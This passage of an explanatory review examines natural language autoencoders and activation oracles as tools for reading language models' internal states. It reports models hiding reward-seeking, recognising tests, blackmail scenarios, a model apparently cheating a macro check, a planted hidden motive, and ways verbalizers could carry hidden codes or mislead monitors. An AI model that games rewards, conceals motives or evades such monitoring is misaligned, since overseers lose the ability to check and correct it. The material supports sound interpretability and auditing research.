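The experiment is good evidence that the rabbit in the description corresponds to something the model uses. If the verbalizer had only guessed a likely rhyme, the edited text probably wouldn't have produced a push that changes the line. The experiment is weaker evidence that the description captures the whole plan. When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the mouse text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement did change the rhyme in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research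 had located the planning. The plan in Opus 4.6 may be mostly at another layer or spread over several tokens.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the push simply made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere, because the edited text contained that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this with a second experiment, in which the user asked for a random odd number while a formula in the model's instructions gave a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions taken at the end of the formula. The resulting push made the model give odd numbers much more often than a push in a random direction did. Neither the original nor the edited descriptions told the model to write an odd number, so the edit seems to have changed what the model represented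 about the reward. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one case the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka, but the word doesn't seem to have been the trigger. The verbalizer's text referred to Russian well before "vodka" came up, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

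They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions named the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, and hardly ever named any other foreign language. The model seemed to have concluded that the user's native language was not English. The researchers therefore suspected that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of a foreign speaker and answer in that speaker's language. They searched the data and found such pairs.

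This would be hard to discover with an activation oracle, because someone would have had to ask about the user's native language. The case is also convincing because the faulty data independently confirmed the guess drawn from the descriptions, so the conclusion depends little on how reliable verbalizers are.

Another case shows how much judgement it can take to interpret descriptions of a model's internal states. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, supported this account. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered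 the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. Readers who saw only the word "deception" might have concluded otherwise.

### Awareness of being tested

Companies test their models in staged situations before release. The results are less informative if a model recognises the staging and behaves better because of it. Some models write in their reasoning that they might be in a test, but a model might represent that possibility internally without writing it down.

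In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and in one transcript its reasoning expressed no suspicion about the scenario. But the verbalizer's text for that transcript included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. Another model then graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as aware if any of the 50 showed awareness of an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. On 7 of those 10, the model voiced no suspicion in any transcript. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general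 readers, reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified (a popular set of programming problems), and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

The comparison with ordinary use is essential because a transcript counts as aware if the grader flags just one of its 50 descriptions, which magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by accident. The researchers took their 5% threshold from a control group of 50 internal coding sessions. The method flagged two of them, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

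Two further checks gave results in the expected direction. Pushing the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested raised or lowered the measured awareness on all six evaluations the researchers tried. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were too small to mean much.

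These checks make it likely that the method picks up something real, but the percentages don't measure how strongly or how often the model believes it is being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, the method found less awareness than the model stated openly, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The grader also counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, though a model could recognise the format of a well-known set of problems without representing anything about who is watching or why.

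Verbalizers have also produced text suggesting that a model was aware of a grader. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, was told not to use macros in a task but used one anyway, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Its written reasoning did not explain the line. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) quotes the verbalizer's text, which described the line as "possibly to cheat detection".

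### The search for a planted motive

In the cases so far, nobody knew the right answer in advance. To test whether natural language autoencoders help an investigator reach a correct conclusion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model in which other Anthropic researchers had planted a hidden motive.

The motive concerns reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 unusual preferences, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so, keeping the other five as a test. Anthropic reports that the model also acted on preferences it had not been trained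 to act on. The preferences have nothing in common except that the model believed reward models hold them. Its general motive was therefore to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

Three teams of people had already played this game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, and they uncovered the motive using interviews, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders. In the 2026 version, the investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no information about the earlier game. Depending on the run, the agent could talk to the target model, search its training data, look up the features of a sparse autoencoder, or read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder. It formed hypotheses, tested them and submitted a report.

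To win, a report had to establish that the target model had learned of its strange habits as documented biases of reward models; listing the habits was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports by fixed rules, which two of the researchers had adjusted until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports. They had also added a rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the target model, because the older rules undervalued reports that relied on it. The new results are therefore not directly comparable with those of earlier AI auditors.

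Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won between 12% and 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical winning run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply, and then read descriptions of the activations across that reply. Some of these descriptions referred to the chocolate as an instance of known reward-model biases.

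The agents' success depended heavily on which documents they could search. Those that could search only documents from early in training often looked up "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. A natural language autoencoder didn't help these agents and may have distracted them. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the source of bad behaviour. For these agents, the autoencoder's descriptions raised the win rate again.

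Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of the set-ups. They had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for the idea that connected the habits. However, the comparison favored the verbalizer. Both tools were trained on general text that did not include the invented study, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the target model, which had already been trained on the study, while the sparse autoencoder had no such knowledge. When the verbalizer named the Oxford study, it may have decoded this from the activation, or the activation may have triggered something it had already learned. The clue would help an auditor in either case, but it would be a reliable report of what that activation contained only if the verbalizer had decoded it from the activation.

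The choice of layer also helped. Both tools worked on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from natural language autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. Investigators of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and might have to train several autoencoders to find out.

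A win rate of 12% to 15% is low for a tool meant to uncover a hidden motive, but repeated runs may make it more useful. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, ten runs would have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report, though somebody would still have to identify a correct one. The autoencoder's descriptions did not help the agents find significantly more of the habits. They mainly helped the agents connect habits they had already noticed.

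### What the explanations cost

A natural language autoencoder takes far more computing than an activation oracle. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone ran for a day and a half on 16 H100 chips (576 chip-hours) and raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. Each autoencoder also covers only one layer of one model.

Using it also takes a lot of computation. Anthropic's verbalizers write about 500 tokens for each activation, so a complete account of a 10,000-token transcript would run to 5 million tokens, roughly the length of forty novels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a longer transcript, and they rule out describing every token that a model produces during its training. People need another AI system to read an explanation of this length for them, just as they need one to understand the model.

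Auditors could do much less work by describing only the most informative tokens. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions to identify these tokens. They looked for descriptions that revealed a known threat, such as a hidden instruction in a document or a word that the model was concealing. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of the tokens achieved about 96% of the success rate of describing every token.

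The best method for choosing the tokens was a small statistical model that used only each token's position in the conversation. It usually did better than measurements of the target model's computation. But it had been trained on similar transcripts, in which the threat tended to appear in the same part of the conversation. It is therefore useful for finding a known threat, but would be a poor guide in a case like the Russian replies, where nobody knew what to look for.

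Another way to save work is to average the activations over a stretch of text and have the verbalizer describe the result, as Bazzani and Mossing did. In one of their tests, a tool was broken and Qwen3-8B made up the information it was supposed to look up. Signs of the fabrication were present throughout the invented passage, so averaging made them easier to detect until the stretch became longer than the passage. But the secret words from the Taboo game were easiest to read at a single token, and averaging made them harder to read.

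In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) report on the public demonstration that Neuronpedia runs for two open models. They gave a verbalizer the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature in place of an activation, and for some features it wrote a passable label without seeing any example text. This would be cheaper than having a leading model study the passages that activate each feature. Lin and Chanin call the test very unscientific and say they don't know why it works.

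### Wider inputs and better questions

The original autoencoder receives one layer at one token, so it can miss information the model stores in other layers or tokens. For some of the Taboo words, Bazzani and Mossing found the secret more often when they gave the verbalizer an earlier layer than the one it had trained on. They built a version that receives 28 layers at once, along with a weighted summary of the earlier tokens. They also added a short final round of training that rewarded claims another model could confirm from the text. The new version did better on most of their tests. When they instead rewarded accuracy throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, largely because it became vaguer.

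In their most interesting result, they asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. The model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays themselves, and this held for almost every way of phrasing the question. The same was true for the age of a blog's author and the period of a book. The model evidently represented information that it could not or would not state when asked.

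However, Claude Opus 4.8, working from the text alone, was much more accurate than either. A stronger model is therefore the better tool for someone who only wants to learn about the writer, but the descriptions are useful for finding out what Qwen3-8B itself had picked up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined the two designs by training verbalizers further on questions with known answers, which turned them into activation oracles. These did better than oracles that started from an ordinary copy of Opus 4.6. But a much simpler preparation, training the model to reproduce the tokens before an activation, often worked about as well and took less compute. Rewording a question could raise or lower these oracles' scores by 10%.

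### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers often retrain a model and then want to know what else has changed. Karvonen and colleagues ran the old and new versions on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one version's activation from the other's, and gave the difference to an activation oracle. If the new version had learned to give risky financial advice, the oracle could mention finance even though the prompt had nothing to do with money.

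Adding and subtracting activations can change a verbalizer's descriptions in sensible ways, even when the verbalizer was trained on whole activations rather than differences between them. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this with word analogies in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the description of the result mentioned "queen". Across thousands of such analogies in four open models, the descriptions contained the right word 80% to 87% of the time and hardly ever contained the subtracted word.

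They also found that an autoencoder made for the original model still worked on lightly retrained copies, with a noticeable loss only in the largest of the four, but was useless on a version of Qwen2.5-7B heavily retrained on computer code. This limits the savings, since a developer who changes a model substantially would have to train a new autoencoder.

For most of the Taboo models, a description of the difference revealed the secret word. The best tokens to examine were often those before the user's message. Activations at those tokens don't depend on what the user writes next, so an auditor could find the secret without a clever prompt and before the model produced any output.

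The method did less well on three models that had learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent used the output of each tool to work out what had changed, and received a grade from 1 to 5:

| Tool | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, an older method that needs no training | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
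| Conversation with both versions, without a view of the activations | 1.80 |

The wording of the descriptions was part of the problem. They tended to open with a text's genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and to mention the financial advice only in passing. Because genre and format kept recurring, the agent mistook them for the important part. The verbalizer picked up this way of describing text in its initial supervised training, where it learned to write descriptions for predicting the next word.

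Further training on differences can correct some of this. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the verbalizer for naming the secret words of six Taboo models, then tested it on seven others. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that contained the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, and the descriptions still rarely contained other models' secret words. In Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the verbalizer still failed to find the words it had almost never found before training.

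## What the text leaves out and what it makes up

The natural language autoencoders for three Claude models recover 60% to 80% of the variance in activations from a few paragraphs of text. The reconstructor could not recover the rest, which could matter a great deal or hardly at all, because variance measures how much activations vary, not how much the model's behaviour depends on them.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. The first is 3 or −3, depending on whether the current token is inside a quotation. The second is 1 or −1, depending on whether the model thinks the user is lying. If all combinations are equally common, the first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. The reconstructor could then recover 90% of the variance from a text that mentioned only the quotation, but 10% from a text that mentioned only whether the model thinks the user is lying, even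 though most investigators would much rather have the second text.

Real autoencoders show a similar mismatch. Throughout training, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its descriptions did best on four of five tests of what they revealed. The three target models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Variance explained also ignores an activation's length, because the researchers rescale every activation to length 1 before training. If a model stores something in the length, the text never conveys it and the score doesn't count it as lost.

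### Words the model is ready to use

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds the directions in a model's activations that make it more likely to output a particular word, immediately or later. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, these directions carry much of the model's reasoning even though they account for little of the variance in its activations.

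A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If someone nudges one number in an activation halfway through the network, the numbers in the final layer shift slightly, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian lists how much each final number shifts for each nudge. On a single prompt, it would mix the model's general readiness to use a word with whatever that prompt happens to call for. The researchers therefore average it over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

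*J = average of ∂(final activation at t′) / ∂(activation at t), for t′ ≥ t*

Here *t* is the position of the activation under study, and *t′* is the same position or a later one. To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by *J* and then apply the model's own last step:

*word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))*

First, *norm* rescales the activation. Then *W*, the table the model already uses on its final activation, turns the result into a score for every token, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities.

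Suppose, ignoring the rescaling, that the score for "spider" is the second number in the final activation, and that the later layers on average turn an activation (*a*, *b*) into (*b*, 2*a*). For the activation (3, 5), the lens computes (5, 6) and gives "spider" a score of 6. The logit lens, an older method, skips *J* and would give it a score of 5, from a number unrelated to spiders at that layer.

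To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. They measured how far the activation pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The answer changed to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed the number. This is evidence against the less interesting explanation that the "spider" direction contained a little of "8".

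The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so enough of these directions could rebuild almost any activation. The researchers therefore asked how much a limited set can rebuild. At a typical token, about 25 directions stand out from random ones. These never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

The answers to two-step questions depend heavily on this small share. For 90 of these questions, the researchers represented the unspoken step by an average activation, found without the lens, and split it into two parts. The part along the lens directions held roughly 10% to 15% of the activation's variance, and swapping that part changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest changed the answer 28% of the time, but only 6% when the researchers also held the lens directions fixed, which stopped later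 layers from writing the new concept back into them.

The rest of the activation also affects what the model does. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that did not name its language. When the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Over a wide range of layers, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions to close to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of whether a text was positive. Most sparse autoencoder features lie outside the lens directions, and many of these track syntax and other bookkeeping.

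The 20% to 40% that a natural language autoencoder loses could therefore be mostly bookkeeping that few readers would care about. But this loss is at least twice the total share that the lens directions cover, so an autoencoder could in principle reach 0.8 without conveying any of them. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and different ways of measuring variance.

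The 10% is probably an underestimate of what a model reasons with. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it misses any concept that takes several tokens to name. Averaging over many prompts also blurs the directions it does have. Swaps of small number words often failed, perhaps because the model handles these numbers elsewhere or because the lens has the wrong directions for them. Blurring does more harm in experiments that change the model than in those that only read from it, because removing a blurred direction leaves part of the concept in place and takes out something unrelated.

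One of the safety results also has a more mundane explanation. The researchers put Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. They conclude that recognising the test had helped restrain the model. But removing the directions also makes those words harder for the model to write, and the lack of a sentence such as "this is a test" in its written reasoning could by itself change what it does next.

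*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also acknowledges that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass these directions, as producing fluent Spanish does. If it did, even a text that covered all of the directions would give readers no warning of the behaviour.

### Themes, names and quotations

Readers can see that a short text is incomplete, but inventions are harder to notice because they look like the rest of the text. In the rhyming experiment, for example, the verbalizer's output included a supposed earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt.

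To study such inventions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the claims each description made about its passage, judged whether the passage supported them, and noted how specific they were. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description could state the theme (records of the Joseon dynasty), name a person (King Jungjong), or give details such as a supposed quotation. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. Most false claims were still related to the passage. For example, the verbalizer referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source on the right subject that the Korean passage did not mention.

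Repetition helps to sort true claims from false ones. The researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims in the final token's description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in earlier ones. But the ten descriptions are not independent evidence. The activations share most of their context, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so its tendencies recur too. An agent that used descriptions to compare two versions of a model relied too much on repetition and mistook recurring remarks about genre and format for the important part.

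False claims appeared at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction improved. On an open model, Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more common. Training should remove false claims if they mislead the reconstructor, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their effect by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim damaged it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences held on average but were too noisy to settle whether any particular claim was true.

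The result for related false claims suggests why training doesn't remove made-up details. If an activation represents Korean court history and the text names the wrong king, the name still moves the reconstruction towards Korean court history. The verbalizer gets some reward for that, and might lose it by leaving the name out. Its early training may also encourage guessing, because it learned from summaries that were themselves Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be thinking about.

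Activation oracles also produce made-up claims, and the question can make these claims more convincing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an oracle and asked it about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks. Its answer was that users had chosen the phrase "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable, which was irrelevant. The researchers found such answers harder to recognize as made up than a verbalizer's inventions.

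All of these tests concern claims that a reader can check against the passage. The error rate could be higher or lower for claims about what the model was planning, which no one can check in the same way.

### Tests for a hidden code

Since the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a code in which the choice of words or the order of paragraphs carries information beyond the meaning of the sentences, which a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, all of which were meant to preserve the meaning. They then measured how well the reconstructor could still rebuild the activations. The fraction of variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

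Two other changes hurt reconstruction more. In one, a model rewrote the descriptions to remove their contradictions, and in the other, it compressed them into two or three sentences. Both changes removed some of the content, so worse reconstruction was expected and is not clear evidence of a code. The results do show that the reconstructor uses some information from passages a careful editor would cut. The writing also got steadily worse during training.

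Paraphrasing can detect a code that depends on wording, but it would miss a consistent swap of meanings. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such a swap. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "penalty" or a synonym whenever the activation represented a reward, and "reward" or a synonym whenever it represented a penalty. If the reconstructor had learned to switch them back, the reconstructions would be just as good, but the descriptions would mislead every reader. A wholesale swap is unlikely in practice, because most descriptions match the theme of the passage. A swap is harder to rule out for words about a model's motives, because the passage contains nothing to check them against.

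Denamganaï also tested whether the two models shared private conventions by giving the verbalizer's descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with it. For an autoencoder built for Qwen2.5-7B, this outside reconstructor was about as good as the original one at telling true statements about a conversation from false ones. For one built for Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better as long as the true statement kept its original wording, so that pair may share some conventions that the outside reconstructor had not learned.

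Readable text may also not be sensible. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which another team started an autoencoder off with implausible claims. That autoencoder reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a standard one, although only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible.

### Pointing at a state and explaining it

Even a description with no invented names and no hidden code might fail to explain anything. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare it to a witness's description of a suspect, which can be good enough for the police to find the person without telling them what the suspect did that night.

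They give the example of a description whose first half lists apologetic words that activate a state, such as "unfortunately", and whose second half interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. If the reconstructor can find the activation from the first half alone, the second half could be missing or false without affecting the score. The verbalizer could have written instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class. If the second half does change the reconstruction, the score depends on whether it moves the reconstruction closer to the original, not on whether it is true. The deletion tests fit this account, since related false claims helped more than unrelated ones.

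The autoencoder's design also supports the argument. An activation's effect depends on the target model's later layers, which turn it into an answer, but the reconstruction score doesn't involve those layers. The score compares two lists of numbers from the same layer, so it would be the same even if the activation had no effect on the later layers.

In the editing experiments, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description changed the rhyme about half the time, and changing "reward" to "penalty" made the model give odd numbers more often. These results seem to contradict Šekrst and Geld. They accept both results but reply that the edited word selected a different activation, and that researchers learned what this activation does only by adding it to the target model and watching the output. The researchers could not have learned this from a high reconstruction score.

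This reply is right about the score, but the descriptions still have fairly good support, because the text about rewards implied a prediction about behaviour that could have failed and didn't. Swapping Texas for California and getting Sacramento is the same kind of evidence. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, that the edit works like an extra sentence in the prompt. On this view, the activation might hold a belief about the reward, a memory of the instructions or just a bias towards certain numbers, and each would have produced the same result. The difference may not matter much to an engineer who wants the model to stop chasing the reward.

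It matters more for awareness of being tested. Measured awareness rose and fell as expected when researchers changed the model's activations, made the prompts more realistic, or compared tests with ordinary use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have risen and fallen in the same way. These checks support the existence of a state that differs between tests and ordinary use, but they leave open whether "the model believes it is being tested" is the right description of it.

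Psychologists have found the same difficulty in people. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Many did not notice and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Their explanations sounded much like genuine ones, and the researchers could tell the difference only because they had a separate record of the choice. There may be no such record for a hidden motive in a real model.

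### Reading the activation or filling in the gaps

A claim can also be true without having come from the activation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, held on 9 March 2002. A verbalizer might mention only an award ceremony, or give the wrong date. It might also recover the ceremony's name from the activation and add the right date from its training. A check against the sentence would then count the date as a success, even if the activation did not contain it.

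In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ask whether these methods reveal anything about the target model that a person could not get from its input and output. Zhao and colleagues cite that paper when they list possible causes of errors, including the verbalizer's own expectations about language. The audit of the model with a planted motive had the same weakness, because the verbalizer began as a copy of a model that had already learned about the invented Oxford study.

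Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn from a description. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a model wrote short true statements about the conversation and up to eight false versions of each, which changed one or two details, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". A judge model then read the autoencoder's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and had to pick the true statement.

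Some sets of statements give themselves away, for example because the rivals all resemble one another. Denamganaï therefore ran the judge again with a description from a different conversation and used that result as a floor:

*gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)*

The score is the share of rival statements that the judge ranks below the true one, with ties counting half. Given the right description, the judge scored 0.615, against a floor of 0.563, so the description closed only 12% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. Reading the conversation itself closed 99.7% of the gap. Descriptions of 93 conversations with Gemma-3-12B closed about 25%.

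The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation they came from. When the wrong answers were true statements about other conversations, methods that used the description or the activation closed 58% to 74% of the gap for Qwen. The autoencoder therefore conveyed what a conversation was about but seldom gave enough detail to rule out wrong answers that were nearly right, as its training would suggest. Other methods did no better at this. An activation oracle's answers gave a gain of 19% for Gemma, although it was given only the prompt "Describe this text." and had to read a layer it had not been trained on. The logit lens gave at most 7%.

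The verbalizer may not be the only cause of the poor result. A single activation near the end of a conversation may not contain every detail of it, and a simple statistical model that used the activation directly gained only 17% for Qwen. The test also used small open models, and Anthropic's autoencoders might do better on it.

Even success on this test would not have shown that descriptions convey privileged information. The target model computes the activation from the conversation, and the verbalizer writes the description from the activation. If the conversation already answers a question, the description can't add to the answer. To show that a verbalizer is useful, a test needs questions that the conversation leaves open.

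Denamganaï tried one such question, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. An otherwise identical run without the hint showed whether it had. In both Qwen and Gemma, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could find this information. But the descriptions of those activations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little about its effect once Denamganaï had removed a shortcut that relied on knowing the right answers.

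Verbalizers do sometimes convey privileged information. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, the oracles recovered some facts about invented people who existed only in the target model's weights. The Russian replies led researchers to faulty training data that the conversations did not reveal. But the hint is a simple, common influence on an answer, and a tool for finding hidden motives should be able to report it.

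### Training verbalizers to invent less

The easiest remedy is to discard claims that do not recur. For activation oracles, this roughly doubled the accuracy on secret words but left about four out of five cases without an answer. Rewarding accuracy during training also reduces false claims, but Bazzani and Mossing found that much of the improvement came from the text becoming vaguer.

Zhao and colleagues split the task between two models. The first reads an activation and tries to reconstruct the original passage without seeing the questions. The second, which has no access to the activation, answers the questions from that reconstruction. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the reconstruction was already missing the information.

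They first trained the reading model to reproduce passages of up to 64 tokens. Then they had it write eight versions of each passage and scored them:

*reward = 0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × names and numbers*

The first two terms measure how well another model can answer questions about the gist and about a detail. The third measures how well the names and numbers match the original, so an invented name lowers the reward. The model then learned to make better versions more likely and worse ones less likely. When Qwen3-4B read activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on gist and detail questions rose from 0.389 to 0.624, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier method. Training only on the better versions hardly helped, so the contrast with worse ones seems essential.

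The clearest test of invention used 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text not in the training data. The finished model, this time based on Llama-3.1-8B itself, invented a patient's name in 10% of cases. An activation oracle and two similar question-answering methods did so in 87% to 99%. But the new model gave the correct name only 3% of the time, compared with 1% to 9% for the others, because it mostly gave no name. By these figures, when it did give a name, it was correct about one time in four, compared with about one time in eleven for the best of the others.

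The scoring of names and numbers doesn't explain the low rate of invented names, which was already 6% before that stage of training and rose to 10% afterwards. The rate is probably low mainly because the model writes a passage instead of answering the question "What is the patient's name?" The later training also reduced accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, which is what the answering model achieved with no information about the patient, and made more than a quarter of the texts on the main test highly repetitive. Because the method is designed to recover the passage, it doesn't describe what the target model was doing with it.

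To check a claim about what the model was doing, Šekrst and Geld propose editing the clause that makes it and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, its score doesn't support the clause, which should be marked as unverified. If it changes, the investigator can steer the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the editing experiments, and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. They also want descriptions to separate these claims from statements that only identify the activation, and to report the error rate for checkable claims alongside the uncheckable ones.

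Running the check on one clause takes little compute, but running it on 500-token descriptions at every position would take much more. The check would also reject some true claims. In the rhyming experiment, the edit often failed even though the model's own rhyme confirmed that "rabbit" was right. A failed edit may mean that the description is wrong, that the reconstructor handled the new wording badly, or that the model keeps the relevant information at another layer.

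## Distinctions a model uses that people have no concept for

A model might rely on distinctions for which people have no concept, and then even a flawless verbalizer would have no words for them. The remedies for made-up claims would not help, because they all work only when an accurate description of the activation exists and the verbalizer has failed to write it.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that this is possible and propose a way to look for such distinctions. They use M for the set of all distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts they already have, such as location, sentiment or refusal. X is whatever remains:

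*X = M − H*

An identifiable pattern in the activations belongs to M only if it tracks some regularity across many contexts and plays a reproducible part in the model's computation. The members of X, which Pierucci and colleagues call xeno-representations, would meet both conditions but have no adequate counterpart among human concepts. The definition doesn't specify what counts as adequate, and much of the disagreement about X is over that question.

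### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues begin with a mathematical argument. They treat a property as a set of activations, so "the model is representing Paris" is true of some possible activations and false of the others. A description, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols. Such strings are countable because they can be numbered in order, starting with the shortest.

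If there were infinitely many possible activations, no numbered list could include every property. Given any such list, we could take a sequence of different activations and build a property that contains the first activation exactly when the first property on the list does not, the second exactly when the second property does not, and so on. This new property would differ from every property on the list. Since all finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, some properties must have no finite description.

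The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that X has any members. It covers every mathematically possible property, and nearly all of these are arbitrary sets of activations that no network tracks. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and leave it to experiments to determine which properties a trained model uses.

The argument also seems to concern the wrong properties. Pierucci and colleagues count "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold *t*" as a description, so a description can be purely technical. If someone ever finds a member of X, they will be able to give its coordinates or the procedure that isolates it, and either is a finite description. Interpretability researchers therefore could not discover the properties that have no finite description.

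Real networks also store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many possible activations. *N* possible activations give 2ᴺ properties, and listing the activations that have a property would describe it completely. The problem is then the description's length. An activation with two numbers that can each take four values has 16 possible states and 65,536 properties. The 26 letters and a space make only 20,439 strings of up to three characters, so most of the properties would need a longer name.

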